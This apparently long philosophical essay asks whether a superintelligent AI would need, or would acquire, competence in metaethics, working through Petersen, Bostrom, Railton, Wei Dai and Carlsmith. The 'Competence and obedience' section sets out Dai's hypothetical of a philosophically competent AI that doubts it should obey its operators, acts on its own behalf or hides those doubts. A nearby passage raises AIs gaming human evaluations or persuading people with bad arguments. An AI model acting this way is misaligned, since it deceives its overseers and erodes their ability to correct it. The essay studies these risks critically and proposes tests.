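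2. So a superintelligence with a complex final goal has to learn what that goal is.
3. Learning a final goal involves reasoning about it, by making beliefs, plans and possible versions of the goal fit together.
4. An AI that reasons this way will take account of the goals of its future selves, then of its designers, and eventually of everyone.
5. Working out how everyone's goals fit together is ethical reasoning, or close to it.

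He takes the first two steps from Bostrom. Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so a programmer would have to define it, ultimately using mathematical operators and memory addresses. Philosophers can't even agree on how to define it in other abstract words.

### What counts as a paperclip

Petersen lists questions that the goal "maximise paperclips" leaves open, even though it sounds easier to program than "maximise happiness". Do staples or C-clamps count? Does a clip count if it is 20 nanometres long, about 1/5,000 of the thickness of a sheet of paper? Does a clip in a computer simulation count? Does an ordinary-looking clip count if it will never hold paper, because the AI has turned all the paper, and everyone who might want to clip it, into more clips?

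What a paperclip-making AI does depends heavily on what counts as a paperclip. If tiny clips count, it can make vastly more of them from the same steel, and if simulated clips count, it might build computers instead of clip factories. If a clip must have some chance of being useful, the AI needs to leave people and paper around, which makes it much less dangerous.

The question about tiny clips seems to be a matter of interpretation. The AI can find out what the company wanted paperclips for, which is a fact about the company. Whether a simulated paperclip is really a paperclip is a more philosophical question, but it belongs to metaphysics rather than metaethics. The AI may not have to answer it, because a company that sells office supplies doesn't want simulated clips, whether or not they count as paperclips.

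The AI comes closest to ethics when it decides whether clips that will never hold paper count toward its goal, because people's survival depends on how it interprets that goal. But it could choose the harmless interpretation without any moral thought, by working out that the company wanted clips that customers could use.

Something like metaethics comes up if the AI asks what makes one interpretation correct. The company's founders may never have thought about clips of 20 nanometres, and there may be several reasonable ways to extend what they did think. The AI would then have to ask whether there is a right answer to discover or whether it must pick one. Moral realists and their opponents have a similar dispute, but this question involves no moral claim, and the AI could avoid it by asking the founders. Interpretation becomes metaethics when the word being interpreted is a moral one.

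### Learning a goal by making it coherent

An AI that aims to make paperclips can learn an instrumental goal, such as mining ore, by checking whether it leads to more paperclips. It has no similar test for a final goal. If it revises the goal to meet some deeper standard, then, as Häggström argued, that standard was its real final goal. If it revises the goal without any standard, the change is arbitrary and the AI has learned nothing. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma.

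His solution is specificationism, the view that practical reasoning partly consists in making vague ends more specific. The standard for doing this well is coherence, which he thinks can guide reasoning but is too formal to count as a goal itself. For example, a paperclip goal that both demands and prohibits clips under 20 nanometres is incoherent, so the AI has to change it. The AI's goals must also fit its beliefs, since it can't coherently aim to make clips out of a material that it thinks doesn't exist.

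Requiring a goal to be coherent rules out some versions of it but often leaves many others. For example, an AI could coherently aim to make only paperclips under 20 nanometres, or to make none that small.

Petersen uses the philosopher Sharon Street's version of future-Tuesday indifference to extend the argument from coherence to other people. Hortense doesn't care about pain she will feel on a future Tuesday, so she books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that she will be horrified when the day arrives and will cancel, so she has to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. A coherent planner avoids this by treating its future selves as partners. Software can copy itself and swap memories, so there may be no fact about which later system is the same agent. On this view, the goal that such an agent passes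 on unifies it over time.

He then extends the idea back to the AI's designers. They aimed the AI at their goal, just as it aims its successors at its own, so it should treat their goals as continuous with its own and make paperclips that people can use. Even if the designer is a mad scientist who wants revenge on her former boss at an office supply store, the AI will see no sharp line between her goals and those of other humans, so it will look for a goal that fits with everyone's.

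This backward step, from the AI's successors to its designers, is hard to accept. The AI has a reason to care what its successors want, because they will affect how many paperclips there are. Its designers' wishes stop affecting that number once the designers lose control of the AI. The AI can also, without contradiction, know that its designers wanted useful paperclips and still want useless ones. Similarly, evolution shaped human desires in ways that led to reproduction, but people who use contraception aren't confused about what they want.

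Petersen acknowledges other gaps in his argument. He cites Allan Gibbard's objection to a similar argument, that a Caligula who wanted to maximise suffering could be thoroughly coherent. He also admits that programmers might be able to specify a paperclip exactly, down to the alloy, shape and size, in which case the AI would have nothing to learn about its goal. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, which seems high because the argument fails if any of its steps is wrong.

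Even if the argument succeeds, it leads to ethics, not necessarily to metaethics. Petersen notes that some theories take rightness to consist in something close to fitting everyone's goals together. Ideal observer theories, for example, define the right act by the judgments of an observer who is impartial and knows all the non-moral facts. But an AI could follow the procedure without asking whether the theory is true, just as a child can add without a view about what numbers are.

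### Moral learning as part of general learning

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Railton suggests that an AI might also learn about morality while learning about everything else. He says that children's moral development keeps pace with their understanding of causes, of other minds and of what might have happened instead, because all of these form "an integrated body of general understanding". Infants notice which adults are competent and helpful, even towards third parties, and use this to decide whom to learn from. At three or four, children will raise their hands before speaking if a substitute teacher tells them to, but if told to jab the next child with a pencil, they refuse and explain that it would hurt the child.

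Railton sees something similar in his students' responses to the trolley problem. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push someone off a footbridge to stop it. His students' judgments seem to depend on what kind of person would push, and whether they could trust that person. When they think someone should do something just as grisly, such as in self-defence against terrorists, they say they would trust that person more. If Railton is right, moral judgment relies on the same ability to model people that an AI would need for negotiation.

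He therefore expects an AI that works with people on open-ended problems to become sensitive to moral considerations as it gains social and linguistic skill. If moral and general learning are entangled in this way, it would be surprising for an AI to understand people extremely well but be blind to morality.

An AI that learned mostly from chip designs and physics simulations would have little social experience. Even an AI with plenty of social experience would depend on the quality of its data. Railton recalls that when he was growing up, heterosexual people could believe all kinds of things about gay people because so few gay people could safely be open. An AI with no experience of digital minds might make similar mistakes about them. Railton also says that moral competence doesn't guarantee good behaviour, just as linguistic competence doesn't make people honest.

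The children in his example seem to have learned a little metaethics. They treat the rule about raising hands as something a teacher can change, but not the rule against hurting people. According to Railton, people have implicit views of this kind about how morality differs from law, etiquette and self-interest, and any non-sceptical metaethical theory has to accommodate them. But the rival theories all try to do so, so the AI can't tell from these views which theory is true. It could make all the usual distinctions and still be unable to answer when the operator asks what wrongness is.

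### "Do what is morally right"

An AI has more difficulty avoiding metaethics when its instructions contain a moral word. In *Choosing the criteria for choosing*, a chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) considers giving an AI the goal of doing what is morally right. Humans understand right and wrong imperfectly, and perhaps understand even less well how to analyse the concept of rightness, so the designers would rely on the AI to understand both better.

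Suppose the operator gives this instruction to the AI that runs the data centre. Before it decides what to do with the billion minds, it has to take some position on each of these:

1. What "morally right" means. If the AI takes it to mean "approved by most people", it will conduct a poll. If it takes it to mean "producing the most pleasure", it will try to measure pleasure.
2. Whether any act is right in that sense, and what to do if none is.
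3. What counts as evidence that an act is right.
4. Which moral theory is true, and what it implies in detail. Even if only pleasure matters, the AI has to decide whether two exact copies of a brain state contain twice as much pleasure as one. If every mind in the data centre has an exact duplicate, this determines whether the AI counts the pleasures of a billion minds or half a billion.
5. How to act while it is still unsure about the rest.

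The first three are metaethical. The instruction supplies the motivation, so the AI doesn't need to settle whether moral knowledge alone would motivate it.

The third is more difficult than it looks. A commenter in the *Superintelligence 24* reading-group discussion (KatjaGrace, 2015) points out that people usually test a moral theory by checking whether it has repugnant conclusions. Our sense of what is repugnant comes largely from our evolutionary history, which an AI doesn't share, so it might be unable to begin such a test. An AI that had read a lot of human writing would know what people find repugnant, but it would still have to decide whether this was evidence about morality or only about people.

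An AI could also get the second question wrong without ever considering it. In his notes, Bostrom discusses the range of possibilities that designers allow an AI to consider. If that range includes only arrangements of particles, the AI can't represent the possibility that there are moral facts beyond the physical ones. He warns that an AI's way of forming beliefs could be good enough to make it effective but not to let it think correctly about possibilities of great moral importance.

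### If there are no moral facts

The AI doesn't need to be certain of its answers before it acts. Bostrom discusses a method called value learning, based on work by Daniel Dewey, in which the AI chooses the action $y$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_{w} P(w \mid E, y) \sum_{U} U(w)\, P(V(U) \mid w)$$

Here $w$ is a possible world, and $P(w \mid E, y)$ is its probability given the AI's evidence $E$ and the action $y$. A utility function $U$ gives that world the score $U(w)$, and $V(U)$ is the claim that $U$ is the right one to use. For this instruction, that means $U$ scores worlds as the true morality does. The AI scores each action by every candidate morality and gives more weight to the more likely ones.

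For example, the AI might give 50% to a theory on which minds have a right not to be killed, 40% to one on which only total happiness counts, and 10% to there being no moral truth. It is choosing between deleting the minds and archiving them:

| | Delete | Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Score if minds have rights (50%) | 0 | 9 |
| Score if only happiness counts (40%) | 10 | 6 |
| Score if there is no moral truth (10%) | 0 | 0 |
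| Weighted total | 4 | 6.9 |

So the AI archives the minds. (These scores assume that different moral theories share a scale, which Bostrom says is problematic in general.)

The possibility that there is no moral truth adds nothing to either total, because no utility function would then be correct. If the AI raised the probability of this possibility to 91% and cut the other two to 5% and 4%, the totals would fall to 0.4 and 0.69, and it would still archive the minds. An AI that used this formula alone would act as if there were moral facts even when it was almost sure that there weren't.

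Bostrom therefore suggests that the AI should shut itself down or fall back on a different goal if it thinks it sufficiently probable that there are no suitable non-relative truths about moral rightness. That goal is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, to the extent that their wishes would agree.

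To apply the fallback, the AI needs to know which theories imply that there are no such truths. Suppose it assigns a probability of 55% to realism, 20% to constructivism, 15% to expressivism and 10% to error theory, and its designers have set the threshold at 40%. If only error theory counts, the probability that there are no such truths is 10% and the AI carries on. Adding expressivism brings it to 25%, still below the threshold. Adding constructivism brings it to 45%, and the AI shuts down or changes its goal.

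Each classification is debatable, since constructivists and most recent expressivists are willing to call some moral claims true. A commenter in KatjaGrace's discussion argues that ethics can be objective without realism if it rests on contracts, game theory or people's existing preferences. The AI would have to decide whether such truths are "suitable", a question its designers may never have considered.

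Bostrom also describes a less demanding instruction, which is to take whichever morally permissible action humanity's extrapolated volition would prefer. It leaves more room for what people want but requires just as much metaethics. The AI must shut down if moral realism is false or if its designers acted impermissibly in creating it with this goal.

Designers could avoid this by doing the metaethics themselves and programming the AI to follow the moral theory they chose. But the AI would then have no reason to stop following the theory if it was wrong.

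### "Do what your user intends"

Even if an AI could work out what was right, people might not want it to act accordingly. Bostrom would prefer to keep one galaxy for humans and other animals even if morality required turning the whole universe into pleasure. So it may seem better to tell the AI to do what its user intends. The AI would then need to understand the user, but this would not require metaethics if all the user wants is free hardware.

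Carrying out a goal can require some metaethics if the operator wants the AI to treat minds rightly. The AI has to work out what the operator means by "rightly", and the operator may have no definite idea. Conitzer mentions a problem, raised by others, about people who care what happens to ghosts. An AI that knows there are no ghosts can't simply do what these people want. If error theory is true, an operator who wants the AI to do what is right is in a similar position. But the AI can usually explain the problem and ask the operator what to do.

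That stops working if the AI is too far ahead of its user. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, imagines humans who are devoted to carrying out the wishes of ants. In one story, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them and release them next to the colonies. The ants couldn't have forbidden this, since they have no concept of an anteater farm, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards.

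In another story, humans try to find out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has ruled that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop quickly. Conitzer doubts that there is always an answer for the Council to find, because ants that understood physics would be very different from real ants. If the Council decided to maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be acting more on its own view of what is good for ants than on anything the ants want.

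An AI in the Council's position would again have to ask what is good, although it was only supposed to follow instructions. Conitzer suggests that aligning such an AI really well might require solving every problem in philosophy. That requirement seems too strong for an AI that frees up hardware for an operator who can check the results. Conitzer also thinks many alignment researchers have a more modest AI in mind, one that people could still usefully direct.

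In practice, then, the three instructions require different amounts of metaethics:

| Instruction | Capacity | Inquiry | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do what is morally right | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Do what your user intends | Needed for some users | Needed when the user's wishes turn on it | Only as the user would want |
| Make paperclips | Not needed | Only if it helps to make paperclips | Not needed |

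The gap between the first two narrows as users become less able to understand what the AI is doing. The paperclip goal still ranks last even if the AI has to interpret it.

### Predicting the debate without taking a side

Perhaps an AI could do all of this just by modelling what people say about metaethics. An atheist can learn Catholic theology well enough to predict how a bishop will answer a question about the Eucharist. Similarly, an AI could learn how realists and expressivists argue and predict what each would say about the deletion, without taking a view on who is right.

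For an AI whose goal is to make paperclips, it is enough to predict how people will respond to moral arguments. If it needs an ethics committee's approval for a factory, it only has to know which arguments will persuade the members, whether or not those arguments are good.

Knowing how a user actually thinks is enough for an AI to follow the user's intentions if it only has to predict how the user will react. It isn't enough if the AI has to work out what the user would think after better reflection. Similarly, someone can predict a pupil's answer to a sum from the pupil's usual mistakes, but they have to do the sum themselves to know what the pupil would answer without any mistakes.

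Extrapolated volition has the same problem. Bostrom imagines a member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist who both accept it as a way to decide the future. Each expects humanity to adopt their view once people know more and reason better, and at least one of them is wrong. The AI can't tell which by modelling their present opinions, because the answer depends on whose reasons are good. If there are moral facts, people who "knew more" would presumably know some of them, so predicting what they would want also depends on metaethics.

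Modelling the debate helps least with the instruction to do what is right. An AI could copy its probabilities from philosophers and give realism the 62% it got in the 2020 survey. But it would then be taking a position on how much their opinions count as evidence, which is part of the third question it had to settle. It needs its own probabilities, even if it doesn't pick a winning theory. Without them, it could tell the operator how each school would respond to the deletion but would have no basis for choosing between their answers.

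## Whether philosophical skill would come with other skills

An AI that has to do what is right must judge arguments about metaethics, not just report who believes what. This takes philosophical competence, meaning skill at reaching well-supported answers to questions that neither experiment nor proof can settle. An AI that has surpassed every scientist might have gained this competence along with its scientific skill. Or developers might have to train philosophical competence separately, and it isn't obvious how they would.

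### Why philosophy might lag behind

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety and the nature of philosophy, has doubted for years that philosophical skill would come automatically. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), he compares future AI philosophy with the image generators of the time, which could produce impressive landscapes but gave people four or six fingers. Hands were hard to generate because they take many poses, are usually partly hidden in photographs, and were mostly small and blurry in the training images.

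Image generators' trouble with drawing hands was never likely to last, because anyone can spot a bad hand, developers can photograph more good ones, and people understand anatomy well. Philosophy presents similar difficulties but lacks these remedies. Good philosophy makes up a small part of what models learn from, and a lot of text labelled "philosophy" doesn't help. Developers can't produce more good philosophy quickly, nobody has a good explicit account of the principles behind it, and it is hard to tell whether an AI is getting better at it.

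Image generators have since become much better at hands, as Dai noted in a later comment. Several leading models of 2025 still couldn't count fingers, though. For a picture showing eight fingers, three gave a count of ten and a fourth gave twelve. The improvement in drawing hands fits Dai's explanation, because the remedies were available for hands, but it doesn't test his prediction about philosophy.

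A commenter suggested that the AI's landscapes were as bad as its hands, and that people are more sensitive to errors in hands. Dai answered that a human who could paint those landscapes would at least get the number of fingers right, so the AI's skills still differed from a person's. If the commenter is right, Dai has more reason to worry, because most readers won't notice the flaws in an argument about moral properties, just as most viewers don't notice the flaws in the landscapes.

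It also matters whether good training data is scarce because good examples are hard to collect or because people can't tell which examples are good. Metaethics seems to have the second problem. Experts have written plenty about it, but the realists and error theorists can't all be right. An AI that learned to imitate all of them would learn how philosophers argue, but not which of them to believe.

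Current training methods may widen the gap. Developers can give a model a maths problem with a known answer, let it make many attempts, and reinforce the reasoning that led to the right result. They can't do the same with "Is wrongness a natural property?" because they have no answer key for it. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, improved on its predecessor much more in subjects with right and wrong answers than in subjects without them, and it was worse at personal writing. This is weak evidence, because o1 is an old model and personal writing isn't philosophy.

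In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai explains why imitating philosophers might not be enough. Philosophers propose new arguments and evaluate existing ones, and their experience gradually changes how they do both. For example, a philosopher who finds the flaw in Moore's argument may become quicker to suspect the same flaw elsewhere. Her papers record her arguments and verdicts but not this change. Developers might manage to train a model to evaluate arguments, then search for the arguments it rates highest. Dai doubts this is safe, because it leaves out everything else philosophers do. The search might also find arguments that get high ratings only by exploiting the model's mistakes.

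He adds that philosophical debates have no clear end point. A proof can settle a question in mathematics, but in philosophy someone can always offer another counterargument. Even if an AI's method would eventually lead it to the truth about wrongness, neither the AI nor its operator could tell when it had reached it.

Timothy Williamson, a former Wykeham Professor of Logic at Oxford, denies that philosophy is so different. As *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) explains, he regards it as a non-natural science, like mathematics. Thousands of researchers advance it in small steps, and their methods overlap heavily with those of other sciences. If he is right, an AI that could automate the sciences should be able to automate philosophy too, with many copies working on different parts of a problem at once. The post's author considers this view worth hearing but thinks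 Dai is more likely to be right.

Running many copies of an AI helps only if someone can pick out their good work. If a thousand copies each wrote one paper a day on whether moral properties are natural, they would produce 365,000 papers a year. It is hard to see how anyone would find the good ones, since software can't judge whether a premise is plausible. One commenter asks why, if philosophy is just another science, people have rough formal accounts of mathematical and scientific reasoning but nothing comparable for philosophy. Logic is arguably a formal account of part of philosophy, but it doesn't tell anyone which premises to accept.

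### Weak and strong philosophical competence

A more hopeful view comes from an online exchange about whether a superintelligence would be philosophically competent. One participant distinguished two kinds of competence:

- Weak philosophical competence is competence at reasoning about complex questions that ultimately have empirical answers, where testing them is out of reach but clear frameworks can lead to better predictions.
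- Strong philosophical competence is competence at all philosophical questions, including those, like metaethics, that don't seem to have any empirical grounding.

An AI would need only the weak kind to predict whether the operator, after learning all the relevant facts, would regret deleting the digital minds. It would need the strong kind to work out whether the deletion would be wrong, unless wrongness turns out to be something science can investigate.

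The participant expects AI systems to have weak competence by the time they approach strong superintelligence. Weak competence would be useful for many tasks, and even mildly superintelligent systems would probably notice this. Developers could also select for it in toy settings where they know the answers and the AI doesn't. For example, they could build a simulated economy, ask several AIs whether a new tax will cause a crash, and keep the training method that leads to the best predictions. The AIs wouldn't be able to run the simulation, so they would have to reason about it.

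On this view, weak competence would also help researchers make AI safe, because it is ultimately an empirical question whether a planned AI would do something that an informed version of its developers would regard as terrible. But the question is empirical only if "informed" means informed about ordinary facts. If it also means knowing the truth about metaethics, predicting the developers' reaction takes strong competence.

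The argument doesn't show that strong competence would follow. The participant who drew the distinction hopes that weak competence might generalise but is quite worried that it won't. The other participant pointed out that high-energy physics and the science of consciousness seem to fit the definition of weak competence, yet an AI could be superhuman in both and still misjudge what people would regard as terrible. The first replied that training an AI to excel in one such subject might not make it good at others, but that an AI that was good at five such subjects without having trained on any of them would probably have the general skill.

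Some of the skill an AI needs to make predictions should also help with metaethics. To predict the effects of an untested tax, an AI has to notice ambiguous terms, find hidden assumptions and keep several hypotheses in mind, as metaethicists do. If Railton is right that moral learning is entangled with general learning, the overlap may be larger. But an AI that makes predictions also learns which premises to trust, because bad premises lead to predictions that turn out wrong. Nothing similar corrects its sense of whether wrongness could be a natural property. So it might become excellent at showing what each theory of wrongness commits people to, but be no better than we are at choosing between them.

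AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* argues that human-level and superhuman AIs would be both philosophical and wise. It treats wisdom as the ability to predict the real-world consequences of an agent's ways of planning and drawing inferences. An AI could be wise in this sense even if it were only weakly competent.

Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), also expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be capable by default of "human-like philosophy", by which he means the kind that humans would endorse on reflection. He worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it. He expects the ability because an AI that is better than humans across the board will be better at this as well. Like the argument from the definition of superintelligence, this reasoning doesn't apply to an AI that we know only to be better at science.

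Carlsmith sees a reason ethics might be harder than other subjects that lack quick tests. Developers can't yet check an AI's predictions about the next decade, but they can grade its predictions about last year and use the results to improve its methods. They never get such results in ethics, because they can find out that people have come to agree about something but not whether those people are right.

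### Three reasons for optimism

*Can AI do philosophy?*, an essay by Bentham's Bulldog that the research group Forethought published in 2026, is more optimistic. It gives odds of about 60% that people could, at least in principle, create AIs able to work out the truth about important moral questions. The essay also says that even AIs that fell short would probably get closer to the truth than humans do, and it gives three general reasons for optimism.

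One argument is that philosophers mostly don't need experiments, so AIs could make progress without waiting for laboratories. The essay acknowledges that this suggests progress would be fast if it happened, but not that it would happen. A reader objects in a comment on Forethought's site that even our knowledge of things nobody can check comes from experience. We believe that stars continue to exist after they leave the observable universe because well-tested physics implies it, and the reader thinks ethics works the same way. If so, AIs couldn't make much moral progress just by thinking. But skill at science would then be more likely to carry over to ethics, because both would depend on learning from evidence.

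The essay also draws an analogy with humans, who seem to know many things they can't verify. Bentham's Bulldog claims to know, for example, that no leprechaun appeared in the bedroom two minutes ago and then vanished. Philosophers plausibly know harder things too, such as that the external world is real. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproduction, but it gave them a general ability to reason that also works for philosophy. Developers will probably aim at philosophical competence more directly than evolution did, so AIs should end up with more of it.

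This is a good argument that general intelligence can produce some philosophical knowledge as a by-product, but it gives less reason to expect metaethical knowledge. Human reason has worked far better in physics, where researchers agree on a great deal, than in metaethics, where less than a third of respondents to the PhilPapers survey supported the most popular answer. If an AI's abilities generalise as ours did, it could be far better than us at both subjects and still be much worse at metaethics than at physics.

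One might object that people know about morality only because moral facts depend on human attitudes, a view called constructivism. The essay gives two replies. First, constructivism would make the AI's job easier, since it could check what people would value under given conditions. Second, nobody can verify constructivism, so anyone who claims to know it is true already accepts that humans have some unverifiable knowledge. The second reply works against someone who claims to know that constructivism is true, but not against someone who only suspects it.

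An AI that can't feel pain might be unable to see what is bad about it. Bentham's Bulldog answers that models pick up human intuitions from their training data, and that current models' answers reflect the intuition that pointless, intense pain is bad. If that isn't enough, developers could build conscious AIs to do the moral reflection. The developers would then have to decide how to treat those AIs before the AIs had worked out how they should be treated.

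The remaining reason is that a world with superintelligence could devote an enormous amount of cognitive labour to finding ways to make AIs good at philosophy. But the AIs might need to recognise right answers before they could tell which methods worked, and the essay also acknowledges this. Bentham's Bulldog is unsure whether superintelligence would bring philosophical ability by default. Careful reflection might only make an AI's beliefs more consistent with one another, leaving it wrong if it started from the wrong intuitions.

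### Methods that work where answers can be checked

The essay's most promising proposal comes from Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", meaning different rules for forming beliefs. One might give more weight to intuitions and another to simplicity. They would see which AI did best on questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as maths, physical science and forecasting, and then ask that AI the questions whose answers nobody can check.

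The essay itself raises the obvious objection that good methods for one kind of question may be bad for the other. A strong preference for simple theories might work well in physics. Applied to the deletion, the same preference could favour a theory on which only total happiness counts over one that adds a right not to be killed. Success in physics supports that conclusion only if the truth about morality is simple in the way physical laws are. Some realists may believe this, but a constructivist who thinks morality depends on what agents would agree to has much less reason to. By trusting the preference here, the developers would therefore already be relying on a view about metaethics.

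Sometimes the test would give no reason to prefer one constitution over another. Suppose two AIs reason identically about everything that can be checked, but one trusts intuitions about particular moral cases and the other ignores them. They will get the same scores in maths, physics and forecasting. They may still disagree about the deletion, and their scores won't show which AI to trust.

Bentham's Bulldog replies that if AIs with very accurate methods in other subjects can't do philosophy well, it is hard to see how we could be sure that any AI had the right answers. One reader on Forethought's site answers that we can still adjust for the differences between philosophical questions and those in other subjects. For instance, we could ask whether the rules an AI follows are plausible in themselves, however well it has scored.

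A reply in the same discussion suggests also testing the AIs on philosophical questions where people are confident of the answer. That would catch an AI that saw nothing wrong with torture for fun. It would help less with metaethics, because realists and error theorists are confident of different answers, and someone would have to choose which to count as correct.

In another plan from the essay, human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether the philosophers agree with it, and developers use the grades to train better AIs. Those AIs grade the next generation, and so on. This requires each generation to recognise philosophy that is somewhat better than what it can produce. People seem able to do this, since it's easier to see that Derek Parfit was a great philosopher than to be one, but another reader doubts that it holds in general.

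Small errors could also build up. If each round of self-evaluation had a 90% chance of rewarding philosophy that was better and not just more impressive, and no later round corrected a mistake, all ten of ten rounds would go right only about 35% of the time. In a podcast from Forethought, Fin Moorhouse is sceptical that such repeated self-evaluation works as well as it needs to. The podcast also raises the worry that people might reject moral conclusions because they seem weird, and so lock in something mediocre.

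The essay suggests trusting answers that different methods and different AIs converge on. This is sensible, but convergence is weaker evidence when the AIs learned from the same human writing, because they may have picked up the same mistakes.

### What present models suggest

Bentham's Bulldog thinks current models answer philosophical questions worse than PhD students and professional philosophers but better than most undergraduates. This is an impression, not a measurement, but if it's roughly right, models have become decent at philosophy without an answer key. That counts against the view that philosophical skill won't come with other skills at all.

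In the dataset of rated conceptual arguments discussed earlier, newer and larger models were also generally better at judging critiques. But scores based on ratings can't show that a model is better than the raters. MoReBench's results on the logic of moral reasoning were less encouraging, though critics think better prompting would bring out more ability.

Testing whether a model's moral verdicts stay the same when a request is reworded would catch some failures. Suppose an AI knows that "delete the minds" and "free up the space they use" describe the same act. If it calls the act wrong under the first description and acceptable under the second, its judgment is faulty on almost any theory. But an AI could pass this test by giving the same wrong verdict every time. Asking models which metaethical view they hold would tell us even less about their competence, because a model that professes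 realism may only be repeating what was common in its training data or what its developers rewarded.

One participant in the exchange about weak and strong competence put the chance that a superintelligence would be philosophically competent by default at 30% or 40%, assuming it was trying to do what its developers wanted. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that AI philosophical competence would be "solved" five years after AGI at 27%. The participant counted an AI as competent if it wouldn't cause an existential catastrophe through bad philosophy. An AI that knew its limits could meet that standard while being mediocre at metaethics, so these numbers are hard to compare with the essay's 60%.

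Given what models can already do, it seems unlikely that an AI could lead the world in science but be unable to follow a debate about expressivism. It seems much more likely that it could be far ahead of every scientist but no better than a good philosopher at choosing between metaethical theories, at least while developers rely heavily on training with checkable answers.

### Leaving metaethics to the AI

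Some people think that humans don't need to solve metaethics, because a suitable AI could do it for them. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Developers can build a superintelligent AI that is aligned with its user's intentions, meaning that it tries to carry out commands as the user meant them.
2. A well-meaning user who tells it to "maximise ethical goodness" intends this to include moral considerations that the user hasn't thought of yet.
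3. The AI will be at least as good as people at working out what those considerations are.
4. So people can leave metaethics to the AI.

The second premise is plausible. If asked, the user would probably agree that goodness might have aspects they were unaware of. They would deny that the command's meaning would change if power corrupted them, or that it gave their friends special treatment. On this view, any clearly wrong choice would also be clearly wrong to the user, so the AI would avoid it.

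The third premise assumes that the AI would be good at metaethics, which is the point in dispute. An AI can be completely devoted to its user's intentions and still be bad at metaethics, just as a loyal assistant can be bad at arithmetic and get the accounts wrong. Such an AI would sincerely try to find out what goodness is, reach a false conclusion and act on it. Avoiding clear mistakes would not help, because a mistake about whether moral facts exist needn't be clear to anyone.

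Defenders of the argument note that even GPT-4, a model from 2023, could describe fairly accurately the kind of world most people want. They argue that a superintelligence that could improve its philosophical skills would surely do at least as well. But GPT-4 could describe a world without cancer or poverty because people had written a lot about wanting one. This shows that it could predict human opinion, but not that it could judge whether that opinion was right. To improve its philosophical skills, an AI would also need a way to tell when they had improved.

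The argument is more convincing as a conditional. If an aligned AI were as good at metaethics as the best humans, it would make sense to let it do the work, since it could do in weeks what takes people decades. But developers would still have to make it that good and find a way to check that it was.

Carlsmith defends a more cautious form of delegation. He thinks a good future probably requires right answers to many philosophical questions, including some in metaethics. But he thinks people don't need those answers now, or even a procedure they know will find them. They can first build AIs that follow instructions and don't go rogue, then use those AIs to help make better philosophers.

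But some philosophical problems may come up too early for this. Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. A highly capable AI can predict how people will react to whatever it says, so it constantly has to judge which ways of influencing them are acceptable. It can't always settle this by asking them, because it may know that one wording of the question will get a yes and another a no. An AI that was supposed to help with philosophy later would need good judgment about this from the start.

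A critical commenter on Carlsmith's essay asks what would happen if AIs overtook people in most areas but lagged in philosophy, since by then it might be too late to stop. The commenter also doubts that human evaluations would stay reliable once AIs became superhumanly good at scoring well on them. In the discussion of Dai's comparison with hands, someone suggested that people would notice the problem, since nobody would employ AI mathematicians who were bad at maths. But an employer can check an AI's proofs, whereas an AI that is bad at metaethics might still sound excellent. Dai worries that AIs optimised for persuasion will be able to convince people with bad philosophical arguments.

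### Competence and obedience

Dai thinks a philosophically competent AI could pose a different problem, because it might doubt whether it ought to obey people. The arguments for every metaethical theory are inconclusive, so a good philosopher should be unsure which one is true, and an AI that was unsure about this would also have to be unsure whether it had a duty to obey.

If a competent AI gave some probability to moral realism, it would have to consider the possibility that the true morality conflicts with what its operator wants, and that it should follow the morality instead. If it thought an agent's real values are those the agent would have after long reflection, it couldn't be certain that its own reflection would lead to human values. Dai thinks a wise human in this position would keep options open while trying to avoid moral catastrophes, and that a competent AI would seemingly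 do the same on its own behalf rather than simply serve its operator.

He infers that training an AI to be obedient could damage its philosophy. It might settle on a strong form of anti-realism, because that view makes it easiest to be sure that obedience isn't wrong. It might profess uncertainty about metaethics in general but never apply that uncertainty to its own values. Or it might realise that it shouldn't be so sure that obeying is right, and hide its doubts.

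Dai's argument assumes that the AI's philosophical beliefs can affect its motivations, which he thinks is true of current designs. If they can't, the AI could doubt that obedience is right and obey anyway. Even if they can, uncertainty doesn't always make the AI more independent, because an AI that suspects its training has distorted its values has a reason to let people correct it. That reason is weaker if the AI also thinks people are bad at philosophy.

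One reply is that the work could be divided among several systems. One AI could do philosophical research without applying the results to itself, a second could use the research to plan on behalf of people or institutions, and simple tools that aren't built to do philosophy could follow instructions. The person who suggested this wasn't sure it would remove the conflict.

Separate systems would at least reduce the pressure on the philosophical AI to reach conclusions that suit its operator, because a different system would take the orders about the hardware. But someone would still have to decide when to consult it. A tool clearing space in the data centre might treat the billion minds as ordinary files, and the operator might not know there was anything to ask about. The planning AI would also need enough philosophical skill to understand the research and notice when it was bad.

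Dai's suspicion about training could be partly tested. Developers could take two copies of a model, train only one to be more obedient, and ask both to assess the same arguments for and against moral realism. If the obedient copy was more critical of realism than the other copy but found no new flaws in it, that would be some evidence that he was right. The test would miss a model that had learned to hide its doubts.

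## What a system that ignored metaethics would miss

Suppose an AI reasons superbly about engineering, politics and most everyday moral questions, but ignores metaethics and never asks what makes a moral claim true. Many of its moral judgments would probably be fine. The worrying errors are the ones it couldn't detect, because it never examines the assumptions that produce them. There are at least five areas where it might make such errors.

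### What "right" means

Any method an AI uses to score acts as right or wrong implies a view of what rightness is, even if nobody chose that view. For example, developers might train the AI to predict which acts people approve of and label those acts "right". The AI would then treat "right" as meaning "what people now approve of". If that definition were mistaken, the AI could not find out from opinion polls, because it would treat every poll as a measurement of what is right.

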